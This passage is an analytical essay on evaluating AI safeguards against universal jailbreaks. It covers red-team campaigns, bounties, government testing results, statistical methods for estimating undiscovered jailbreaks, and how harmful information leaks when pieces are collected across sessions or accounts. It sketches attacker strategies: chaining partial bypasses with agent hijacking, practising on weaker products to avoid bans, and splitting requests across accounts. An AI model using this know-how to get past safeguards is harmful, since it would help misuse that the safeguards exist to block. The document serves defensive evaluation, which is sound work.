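Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a larger contest through its online arena. Participants made 28,367 attempts on ten bioweapons rubrics and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, for an attack success rate of 0.98 percent. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. It concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two were errors in the rubric grading. The safeguards blocked participants about once every four messages.

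The 0.98 percent figure averages over skilled and unskilled participants and over good and hopeless ideas, so it doesn't give the chance that a skilled attacker eventually succeeds. The six types are more informative, because an attacker needs only one method that works. The review of 60 examples is also informative, but it leaves more than 200 reports unreviewed, and a rare variant within one of the six types could have got past the monitor. The frequent blocks are arguably the most encouraging result for OpenAI, because each one slows an attacker down and may give the enforcement system evidence to act on.

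FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some layers but not all. It concluded that the product seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way. It then spent 80 hours in one week testing GPT-5 and found several more partial vulnerabilities, along with a potential attack that bypassed the whole monitoring system but substantially reduced output quality. It also found one general-purpose technique that got past some of the layers and could have extracted some information, though OpenAI expected its use to trigger enforcement.

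A partial bypass can still be useful to an attacker, who may combine it with another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems for the American government, found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the full chain worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The case concerns control of the agent's computer and the user's accounts rather than a universal jailbreak, but partial weaknesses in safeguards can be combined in the same way.

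Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run public bounties for universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested classifiers that check prompts and answers against written rules about what is allowed. In the first bounty, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so the result is weak evidence about how well a version that ordinary customers could use would resist jailbreaks.

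Anthropic then put a more usable version online for a week in February 2025, with eight levels to pass. Of 339 participants, four passed every level, but only one used a universal jailbreak. Two others used several narrower ones. Counting only universal jailbreaks would have shown one success, even though several people obtained all the answers. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. The next generation of these classifiers did better. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of red teaming had found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

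Anthropic's bounties and UK AISI's tests differ in almost every condition, so their results can't show which company's safeguards are harder to break. Bounty participants saw roughly what a customer sees and had to cover a fixed list of questions, while UK AISI's experts could see the monitors' reasoning. A fair comparison would require the same testers to attack both systems with the same requests and access.

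### What an automated search adds

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using several methods, including reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model improves by trial and error. The search took over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI.

OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak from the search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of interactions with software tools. It counted an attempt as a success only if the attacker completed the task despite all the safeguards.

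| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, early safeguards switched on | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The first two figures show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability, so the drop from 83.0 to 10.0 percent came from blocking. The early safeguards stopped most tasks even though the attack was the best the search had found.

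A success rate per task can hide a very high success rate per step. Take the earlier formula $p^n$, for an attempt that ends at the first block, and suppose that a typical task needs 200 interactions. The jailbreak preserved about $10.0/83.0 \approx 0.12$ of the tasks the model could otherwise solve, so

$$p^{200} \approx 0.12, \qquad p \approx 0.989.$$

Under these assumptions, the attack would get through in about 99 percent of individual interactions but complete only one in eight of the tasks the model is capable of. It would look like a nearly perfect universal jailbreak in a test based on single answers. Both figures would be accurate, and which one matters depends on the threat model. For a long cyber operation, the task figure is more relevant, unless the attacker can retry each blocked step.

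The last figure, 0 percent, covers only this one attack. OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to strengthen the safeguards and then measured the same attack again. The result shows that the fix worked against this attack, but it is much weaker evidence about other attacks, because the fix was based on this one. The attack was also the best one against the old safeguards. Once OpenAI changed them, some other attack became the best, perhaps one that had ranked far down the list.

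To learn how strong the new safeguards are, OpenAI would have to repeat the search against them with a similar budget and report the best attack it found. The card includes no such figure, though OpenAI says it will continue automated red teaming after release. In the same release, UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round. The large automated search evidently missed attacks that skilled people could find, although it is unclear from the published account which of UK AISI's rounds came after the fixes.

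The results of GPT-6 Astra's automated tests need to be read with similar care. The system card describes a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote these prompts to jailbreak past GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse on them, as OpenAI acknowledges. To test whether Astra could resist more than familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to make training data. This is a good design, and Astra refused most attacks.

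This test and a second one, in which attackers adapt over several turns, both target the model without its production safeguards. The adaptive test counts a success only if the model withstands all $n$ attempts in the attack budget, which is a stricter and more realistic standard than an average. For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyber jailbreaks. If ten attacks were independent and the model refused each with that probability, it would withstand all ten only about 41 percent of the time.

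### How long a jailbreak takes

Since testers keep finding jailbreaks, the time they need is often a better measure of progress than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested. It also describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this difference as an increase from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak.

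In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI's Xander Davies (2025) reported that the underlying time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, a factor of 42. This is a large improvement, but 7 hours is less than a working day, so the ratio alone makes the barrier to a well-funded attacker look bigger than it is.

The improvement also covers only part of what a model can do. Davies compared about 5 hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies had invested in blocking a small set of requests, and the rest stayed easy to unlock. This difference can mislead readers of a system card in either direction. A model with strong biological safeguards may produce abusive text soon after release, and screenshots of that text are weak evidence of whether its biological safeguards work.

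Resistance to jailbreaks also varies widely between companies. Davies said that jailbreaking one provider's latest model might take 30 minutes, while another's might take five hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$), which supports his view that the gains come from engineering work on safeguards. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will be safer just because it is more capable, or that a competitor's good result applies to its own product.

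The 2026 results don't extend the upward trend. UK AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in April, and often only hours to break GPT-5.6's in July. Yet OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The safeguards may have improved more against ordinary misuse than against experts, or UK AISI may have become faster as it learned how they worked, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

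A time-to-jailbreak figure is also less precise than it looks. Searches involve luck, so one team might find in six hours a jailbreak that would take an equally good team sixty. The figure may or may not include time spent on earlier models, which matters a lot if old attacks still work. And if a team stops after 80 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, its result is "more than 80 hours", which can't be averaged as if it were a measured time. A useful report would give the number of independent searches, the length of each one (including those that failed), and what each team knew at the start.

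### Inside access against outside numbers

Developers can fairly object that the most alarming of these results came from testers with advantages no ordinary attacker has. UK AISI had access to prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy guidance, helpful-only versions of the model and the monitors' reasoning. OpenAI also switched off its account bans and some other protections so that the testers could examine one part of the system at a time. OpenAI argues that these conditions let UK AISI find failures that would be much harder for a malicious user to reach.

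UK AISI's view, as OpenAI reported it in September 2025, partly supports the objection. By the end of the biological testing, universal attacks on the full moderation system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags during development. UK AISI thought that usage monitoring would probably flag a malicious actor who tried the same thing, and that a ban would eventually follow. An attacker capable of developing a universal jailbreak might therefore be banned before finishing it.

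Attackers also have advantages the testers lack. There can be far more of them, they have no launch date to meet, and only one of them has to succeed if that person shares the method. Suppose that inside access and the absence of bans made UK AISI twenty times faster than an outsider. The six hours it took to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards would then become 120 hours for an outsider, which is three weeks of full-time work for one person or four hours each for thirty people who divide the search well. The factor of twenty is invented, and bans might make it much larger, but the attack remains feasible even with a generous allowance for inside access.

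Bans also protect less if an attacker can use another system for the work most likely to get an account banned. In the work that produced the seven attacks on ChatGPT agent, UK AISI developed its early attacks against an older model and an earlier set of safeguards. An outsider could try something similar by practising on a product with weaker enforcement, then using only what works on the target. These results don't show how often jailbreaks transfer from one developer's system to another's.

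Inside access helps testers find weaknesses that already exist. When UK AISI finds a jailbreak that works on the product as customers use it, that is strong evidence that such a jailbreak exists and that an outsider who had it could use it. It is much weaker evidence about how long an outsider would need to find it. If the jailbreak has only been shown to work with a protection switched off, it shows a weakness in one layer, and the developer has to test it again with everything switched on before counting it against the whole system.

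The outside campaigns, Gray Swan's contest and Anthropic's bounties, give a better estimate of the effort an outsider would need, because participants faced conditions closer to those of a real attacker. But their failures are weaker evidence that no jailbreak exists, because they had fewer clues and most of them were probably less skilled than the people at UK AISI.

A developer could measure the value of inside access by recruiting teams of similar skill and giving half of them the monitors' reasoning, the policy text and immunity from bans. The other teams would use ordinary accounts that the developer can ban. Both groups would work on the same requests for the same number of hours. Comparing their times would give a measured value to replace the invented factor of twenty, and the number of accounts the outside teams lost would show how much of the protection comes from enforcement. None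 of the system cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 reports such a comparison, so for now a developer that discounts UK AISI's findings because of inside access is relying on its expectation of how large the discount should be.

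## Estimating the chance of a jailbreak nobody has found

Any current model probably has some universal jailbreak, so estimating how quickly people would find one is more useful than asking whether one exists. Red-team results provide some evidence about this even when the team found nothing, and a few standard methods turn that evidence into numerical estimates. These estimates are often less reassuring than "no universal jailbreak found" sounds.

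### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a red team attacks a set of safeguards for 400 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. Assume that finds happen at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of no finds in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. The higher the rate, the more surprising an empty result would be. Setting the chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

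$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

For 400 hours, the limit is $3/400 = 0.0075$ finds per hour, or one every 133 hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After $n$ operations without the complication, the upper limit on its risk is $3/n$, provided $n$ is more than 30.

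The 95 percent confidence attached to this limit means that if the rate were higher than 0.0075, a 400-hour test would have found a jailbreak at least 95 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 0.0075.

Attackers may search for far longer than testers. A hundred people who each spend 100 hours search for 10,000 hours in total, and at 0.0075 finds per hour they would make 75 finds. Many of these might be the same jailbreak, but an attacker needs only one. The test therefore can't rule out that attackers would be almost certain to succeed. To bring the limit down to one expected find in 10,000 attacker hours, the red team would need 30,000 hours without a find. To show with the same confidence that attackers have less than a 5 percent chance of finding anything in that time, it would need about 584,000 such hours, or nearly 300 years of full-time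 work for one person.

Predicting the next find presents the same difficulty. Suppose the developer initially treats every possible rate of finds as equally plausible. After $T$ hours without a find, the chance of another $x$ hours without one is $T/(T+x)$. After 400 hours without a find, that chance is 50 percent for the next 400 hours and 3.8 percent for the next 10,000. The developer could be 95 percent sure of no find only for the next 21 hours.

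*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose five teams each attack a different pathway for 400 hours and find nothing. Adding the five limits gives 0.0375 finds per hour in total. But if the total rate were that high, the chance of all five teams finding nothing would be about one in three million. The correct limit on the total is 0.0075, the same as for a single pathway, because all five results are evidence about the sum.

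### Whose hours the limit covers

People who test ordinary software have the same problem. Many use fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes asking a security company, whose fuzzer can help certify medical devices, how it decides that a fuzzer has run long enough without finding a vulnerability. The company said it relied mostly on experience.

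Böhme argues that statistics can do better, but his estimates cover only an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. The limit of 0.0075 likewise covers only attackers who search about as well as the red team did, or worse. For attackers who are three times as productive per hour, the limit is 0.0225, which allows up to 225 finds in 10,000 hours.

The limit also covers only what the testers could have found. Böhme gives the example of an Android app with a vulnerability that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find it, however long it runs. Similarly, a red team that works only in English through the chat window provides almost no evidence about attacks in other languages or through the API.

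Testers must also recognise when an attack has succeeded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives advice on interpreting medical studies, says that a report of zero events raises the questions of how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. In red teaming, detection depends on the graders who decide whether an answer contains prohibited help. If they recognise only half of the real successes, the limit doubles to 0.015 per hour. A developer can measure the share they recognise by adding known successes to their queue without telling them.

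The assumption of a constant rate is probably the weakest, because testers learn. Some fuzzers also improve as they run, because they build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, since the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. An engineer who trusts the estimators might stop a search that needs to run orders of magnitude longer. A red team probably also has a better chance of finding a jailbreak in its 400th hour than in its first. Forty people who work ten hours each may never reach the stage at which one person with 400 hours would start to succeed, but the rule of three treats the two tests as identical.

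Some critics doubt that testers should extrapolate at all. Böhme reports that Rushby compared software with a bridge. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, so nearby loads have similar effects. In software, a tiny change in the input can produce completely different behaviour. Böhme replies that modern sampling statistics don't require continuity. This seems right for a fuzzer that keeps drawing inputs from the same source, but it is less convincing for jailbreaks, because attackers choose inputs that the developer's testers are unlikely to have tried.

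### Learning from the jailbreaks testers did find

A developer can better estimate the chance of an undiscovered jailbreak if its red team has found several jailbreaks than if it has found none. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed, such as when they sample insects in a rain forest. Böhme hypothesises that the rare species in a sample carry the most information about the missing ones. Ecologists have probably missed few species if they have seen each species in the sample dozens of times, but many if they have seen a lot of them only once.

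The Good-Turing estimator makes this precise. Let $n$ be the number of findings and $f_1$ the number of types that appear exactly once. The chance that the next finding belongs to a new type is approximately

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If the testers had made all their other findings first, a given finding would have been new only if it was the sole example of its type, so the share of such findings is $f_1/n$.

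In an invented example, testers report 60 successful attacks, which the developer sorts into 15 techniques. Six of the techniques appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is $6/60$, or 10 percent. If the 60 successes came from 6,000 attempts, the estimated chance that the next *attempt* succeeds with a new technique is $6/6000$, or 0.1 percent. The developer should say which of the two probabilities it is reporting.

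Böhme also gives formulas for estimating how many types are missing and what further testing would find. If $f_2$ types appear exactly twice, the estimated number of undiscovered types is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, which in the example is $36/6 = 6$. Another 60 successful attacks should reveal about four of the six and reduce the chance that the next one is of a new type from 10 percent to 3.6 percent. A developer can use these estimates to decide whether another month of red teaming is worth the money.

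Gray Swan's contest on GPT-5 shows how misleading a Good-Turing estimate can be. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each of the six types of jailbreak. No type appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next report would be of a new type is zero. Yet for the same release, UK AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer. It may have belonged to one of the six types, but none of the 60 examples got past the monitor with prohibited content. The estimate covers only what the same contestants would find next if they continued in the same way, and UK AISI's experts had different skills and much more access.

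The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts reports into types. A broad enough type can include any strange attack, which makes $f_1$ small, while very narrow types make almost every report unique. The developer should set the sorting rule before the campaign starts. Testers may also share discoveries, as they did through a common chat channel in the GPT-5 API campaign. If they don't report what a colleague has already posted, the count misses repeats and the estimate is too high.

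Good-Turing can still be useful when nobody has found a universal jailbreak, because testers usually find some partial bypasses. The developer can count those as types and estimate the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type. If a universal jailbreak would also count as a new type, the chance that the next attempt finds one is at most the chance that it finds any new type. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) uses the same reasoning for software, where the chance of finding a new bug is at most the chance of reaching new code.

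Lee and Böhme also show how the Good-Turing estimate can exceed 1, the maximum for a probability. In their illustration, the 100th run of an imaginary program reaches a long stretch of code that no earlier run had touched. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives three runs out of 100 and an estimate of 0.03. On real programs, the median error of their method was one-fifth of Good-Turing's. A red team should likewise count a submission once, even if it combines five new tricks.

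A developer could also use the rate of new discoveries to decide when to stop searching for jailbreaks. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) discusses stopping a fuzzer when it finds fewer than, say, ten new branches of a program in 15 minutes. A falling rate is harder to interpret when people do the searching, because the safeguards may have few weaknesses left or the team may have run out of ideas. Bringing in a fresh team would help to show which.

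### Comparing two teams' findings

With a second team, the developer can also use capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If most do, the first catch included most of the fish in the lake.

As an invented example, one team finds 7 jailbreaks and another finds 5, with 2 in common. The first team found two of the second team's five, which suggests that it found about 40 percent of everything there was to find. That would make the total $7/0.4 = 17.5$. Chapman's formula adjusts this for small samples:

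$$\hat N = \frac{(7+1)(5+1)}{2+1} - 1 = 15.$$

The teams found ten different jailbreaks between them, and an estimated five or so remain unfound. This estimate is very rough, with a standard error of about 4.5. It would have been 12 if the teams had found only one jailbreak in common, and 2 if they had found three in common. The developer's answer therefore depends heavily on whether two similar attacks are classified as the same jailbreak.

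The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a jailbreak the first team found than any other. But both teams have probably read the same papers and start with the same well-known techniques, so they will overlap on the easy jailbreaks. That overlap makes the first team's coverage look better than it was, so the estimate of five is probably too low. Some jailbreaks may also be so hard to find that neither team had a realistic chance, and the estimate leaves those out.

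Patching the first team's jailbreaks before the second team starts can make the estimate too high, because the second team can't find them again and the overlap falls, perhaps to zero. Telling the teams to look in different places has the same effect. The developer should give both teams the same frozen version and the same instructions, and keep them from talking to each other. It can still fix faults in the product immediately if it leaves the test copy alone.

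### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Counting methods treat each attempt as a success or a failure, so they lose information about near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the near misses to predict what will happen when many more people try. A model can respond to the same prompt in different ways. For example, it might refuse 999 times and comply once. The paper calls the share of responses that show the unwanted behaviour the prompt's "elicitation probability".

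Most prompts have a tiny elicitation probability, but the worst prompt in a large collection may have a substantial one. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow the pattern

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for floods and storms. It says that under fairly general conditions the extreme end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape. They fit a line to the ten worst prompts in the test, on a suitably transformed scale, and extend it.

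In a hypothetical example, the worst prompt in 100 works once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 100. If $Q$ is the worst prompt's success rate, $-\ln Q$ has halved from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with every further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will work about once in 10 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in three. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no successful jailbreak.

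The method can also estimate the chance that at least one of many prompts succeeds, which can be high even when each prompt rarely works. If each of 10,000 prompts works once in 10,000 tries on average, an attacker who tries each of them once has a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling full answers. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000.

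The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method. Since 72 percent of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, and these errors would lead a developer to underestimate the risk.

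A smaller experiment was closer to real jailbreaking. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. The method looks promising when enough of the test prompts have a measurable chance of working.

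These experiments differ from a forecast of universal jailbreaks in several ways. The prompts all came from the same automated process and didn't adapt to the model's answers. Each prompt targeted one substance, so a successful one was at most a narrow jailbreak. The experiments also covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is an increase of six. Jones and colleagues regard this as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because the line is fitted to ten points and may not stay straight.

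A developer could adapt the method by sampling jailbreak strategies instead of single prompts. For each strategy, it would measure the share of prohibited requests that get past every layer, then forecast the share for the best strategy in a larger sample. The forecast would apply to attackers who pick strategies at random from the same collection, but attackers who improve a promising strategy step by step would do better than it predicts.

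A more recent approach uses real conversations instead of artificial prompts, but it doesn't estimate failures as rare. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write the final answer, and counted how often that answer broke OpenAI's rules. It predicted, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate the harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with GPT-5.5's real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly in rarer categories.

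This accuracy is impressive for common violations, but universal jailbreaks that get past every layer are presumably much rarer than harassment. If OpenAI found none in 100,000 simulated turns, the rule of three would limit the rate to 3 in 100,000, which still allows 30,000 in a billion turns. The conversations also come from people who used the old model and its safeguards, so they can't include attacks that someone will invent for the new one.

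### Why the layers don't multiply

Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards is another tempting way to estimate the risk, but it has the same weakness for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent. On the experts' challenging prompts, OpenAI found that GPT-5 gave a safe answer 92.1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent and the monitor's recall is again 83.8 percent, the chance that both fail is

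$$(1-0.921)(1-0.838) = 0.079 \times 0.162 \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 percent. Allowing for items that the topic classifier never passes to the monitor raises this to about 1.5 percent.

The two percentages come from different test sets. The experts wrote their prompts to get prohibited answers from the model, whereas the monitor's set includes jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version of it and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. On other prompts that resembled real traffic, GPT-5 gave a safe answer 95.7 percent of the time. Using that rate, the same calculation gives 0.7 percent.

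The separate tests didn't measure what share of GPT-5's own harmful answers the monitor misses, so the joint failure rate on the expert prompts could be anywhere from 0 to 7.9 percent.

OpenAI has some favourable evidence about how often its monitor misses jailbreaks. In its review of 60 examples from the GPT-5 contest, the monitor would have blocked all 58 that contained prohibited content. If those examples were independent, the rule of three would put the 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate at about 5 percent. But the 58 came from only six types of jailbreak, and examples of the same type probably succeed or fail together. If OpenAI effectively had six independent observations, the exact limit would be 39 percent. The appropriate limit lies somewhere between these figures, so developers should report the number of distinct techniques as well as the number of examples.

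A universal jailbreak violates the assumption that safeguard layers fail independently, because it makes them fail on the same request. Suppose 13 of 1,000 test prompts get past every layer. If the 13 have nothing in common, an attacker who picks a method at random gets about 1.3 percent of requests answered. If all 13 use one technique that works on any request, an attacker who knows it gets nearly every request answered. The average success rate is 1.3 percent in both cases, so a developer should group its results by technique and report the highest success rate alongside the average.

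Even if the multiplied figure of 1.3 percent is correct, retries raise an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker tries 100 variations of one request, each with an independent 1.3 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 73 percent. The multiplied figure is a reasonable estimate only for a single attempt by someone who doesn't know which methods work.

### What experts can add

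These methods, including the rule-of-three limit, leave out things that experts know. An expert may know that the red team never tried a particular family of attacks, that two layers share a weakness, or that testers broke every earlier version within a day.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior knowledge is especially valuable when nobody has seen the event. A prior states which rates seem plausible before the test, and the data then update it. Priors chosen to be neutral, so as to avoid relying on expert opinion, give conflicting answers. After 400 hours without a find, treating every rate as equally plausible gives an average estimate of 0.0025 finds per hour. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.00125. Over 10,000 attacker hours, those rates imply averages of 25 and 12.5 finds.

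An informed prior at least makes experts' disagreement visible. In an invented example, one group of experts thinks the new safeguards resemble an older system on which testers made 2 finds in 400 hours. Adding the new test, which made no finds in 400 hours, gives 2 finds in 800 hours, an average of 0.0025 per hour. Under a gamma distribution, a standard model of the uncertainty, there is a 90 percent chance that the rate lies between 0.0004 and 0.006, so 10,000 attacker hours would produce between about 4 and 59 finds on average. A second group prefers to compare the safeguards to a system with 6 finds in 400 hours, which gives an average three times as high, 0.0075 per hour, once the new test is added. The developer should report both estimates, because the choice of comparison affects the result more here than the 400 hours of testing do.

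According to the same source, using upper limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions, because people then treat the limits as best estimates in later calculations. Suppose an old safeguard has survived 3,000 hours of testing and a much better new one has survived 100, so their upper limits are 0.001 and 0.03 finds per hour. A developer that picks the lower limit will keep the old safeguard because it has been tested for longer. It would do better to compare the full range of plausible rates for each safeguard and keep the upper limit for the published claim.

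Expert judgement can be wrong, and experts who work for the developer have an interest in the answer. Developers can test the experts' judgement because they run red-team campaigns for every major release. Before each campaign, they can ask the experts to predict how many hours the testers will need to find their first universal jailbreak, then compare the predictions with the results. Outsiders would have much better grounds for trusting an estimate from experts whose last ten predictions were public.

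### Claiming a bound, a range or an ordering

A test that finds no universal jailbreaks supports an upper bound on the rate of finding them, as long as the bound specifies whose search it covers. For example, a developer could write that if people with its red team's skill and access found universal jailbreaks at a rate above 0.0075 per hour, a 400-hour test would have found one at least 95 percent of the time. Shortening this to "the risk is below 1 percent" changes its meaning, because 0.0075 is a rate per hour and the total risk depends on how long attackers search.

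To give a range, the developer also needs either enough finds for Good-Turing or capture-recapture, or a prior it is willing to defend. It must then estimate how attackers differ from testers, which is usually the largest uncertainty and isn't covered by any of the formulas. If attackers could be anywhere from one-tenth to three times as productive as testers, a range of 4 to 59 finds widens to roughly 0.4 to 180.

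Ranking safeguards by risk is easier to defend than estimating the risk of each one, because some of the unknowns cancel. If attackers are three times as productive as testers against both the old and the new safeguards, their order stays the same. Jones and colleagues made a similar comparison when they used their forecasts to choose which of two models would write the more effective attack prompts within a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better model only 63 percent of the time overall, against 54 percent for always making the more common choice. When the true difference was more than a factor of 100, they were right 79 percent of the time.

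Even ranking two sets of safeguards by strength takes a decent amount of data. Suppose testers found 6 jailbreaks in 400 hours against the old safeguards and 1 in 400 hours against the new ones. If the two were equally strong, a split at least that favourable to the new safeguards would still happen about 6 percent of the time. The comparison also fails if the developer built the new safeguards around the testers' favourite attacks, because the improvement would then be smaller against attackers who use other methods.

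## Measuring what leaks across many answers

A person can collect harmful information from answers that safeguards correctly allowed, and counting jailbreaks misses this incremental leakage. To measure it, a developer has to grade everything the person collected and compare it with what the same person could have collected without the model. Most published safeguard tests can't do this because they grade one answer or one conversation at a time.

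### Four ways to collect the pieces

The AI tutor from the earlier example is allowed to give hints but not to write out a finished proof. A student can still assemble the proof in at least four ways, which differ mainly in who could see all the pieces.

The student might ask for more and more detail in one conversation, starting with the general idea and ending a few words short of the full proof. That conversation contains all the evidence, so the developer can measure the leakage by grading complete conversations.

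If the student opens a new conversation for each hint, perhaps days apart, a grader needs the whole account's history. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a real case in which people using fake identities to apply for remote jobs used language models at each stage of recruitment. They asked for things like cover letters and answers to interview questions, which many honest applicants also want.

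Five classmates could each ask for a fifth of the hints from their own accounts, so no single account's history would contain the full proof. To test for this, evaluators have to pool the answers from several accounts before grading them.

The student could also get some hints from another company's tutor and the rest from a textbook, so no developer would have a record of them all. A developer can still measure how much its own model contributes by letting testers use any source they like and then repeating the test without its model.

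The leakage entry in OpenAI's list of remaining risks for ChatGPT agent covers increasingly detailed answers and harmless information combined across sessions. It doesn't cover information from other companies' models or the open web.

### Leakage as a change in belief

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, give a formal definition of leakage that works for any number of answers. An attacker has a harmful question and some belief about the answer. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before using the model, and $p_1$ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

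$$L = p_1 \log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit, and the logarithm measures how many times the attacker's probability has doubled. Multiplying by $p_1$ gives less weight to a rise that leaves the attacker with almost no idea of the answer. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore leaks about 2.85 bits, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 leaks about 0.03 bits, although the logarithm is the same for both.

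If several answers to the question would be harmful, the total leakage is the sum of the leakage for each harmful answer, and harmless answers are excluded. An attacker who becomes certain of a wrong and harmless answer has learned nothing the developer wanted to withhold, but this would count as a failure of the safeguards under the standard measure of shared information.

The definition doesn't depend on whether any single answer broke a rule. Glukhov and colleagues call someone who gathers information this way an "inferential adversary", in contrast to a "security adversary", who succeeds only by getting the model to produce a specific prohibited output. Attack success rates measure only how often security adversaries succeed.

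A developer could try to limit the leakage from each exchange to some small amount $\varepsilon$. The limit applies to the average over the answers that the model might give, and it has to hold for the most revealing question anyone could ask and for every starting belief that the developer considers. Glukhov and colleagues prove that over $k$ exchanges in separate conversations, the total leakage is at most

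$$k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j,$$

where $D_j$ measures how far the $j$-th exchange depends on the earlier ones, apart from their common link to the harmful answer. If there is no such dependence, the limits simply add up.

### A secret with 1,024 candidates

Suppose a secret is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates. Identifying it takes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. The model answers a question that sounds harmless, and the answer rules out a quarter of the candidates. That leaves 768, so for the moment ignoring the factor $p_1$, the answer has leaked

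$$\log_2 \frac{1024}{768} \approx 0.415 \text{ bits}.$$

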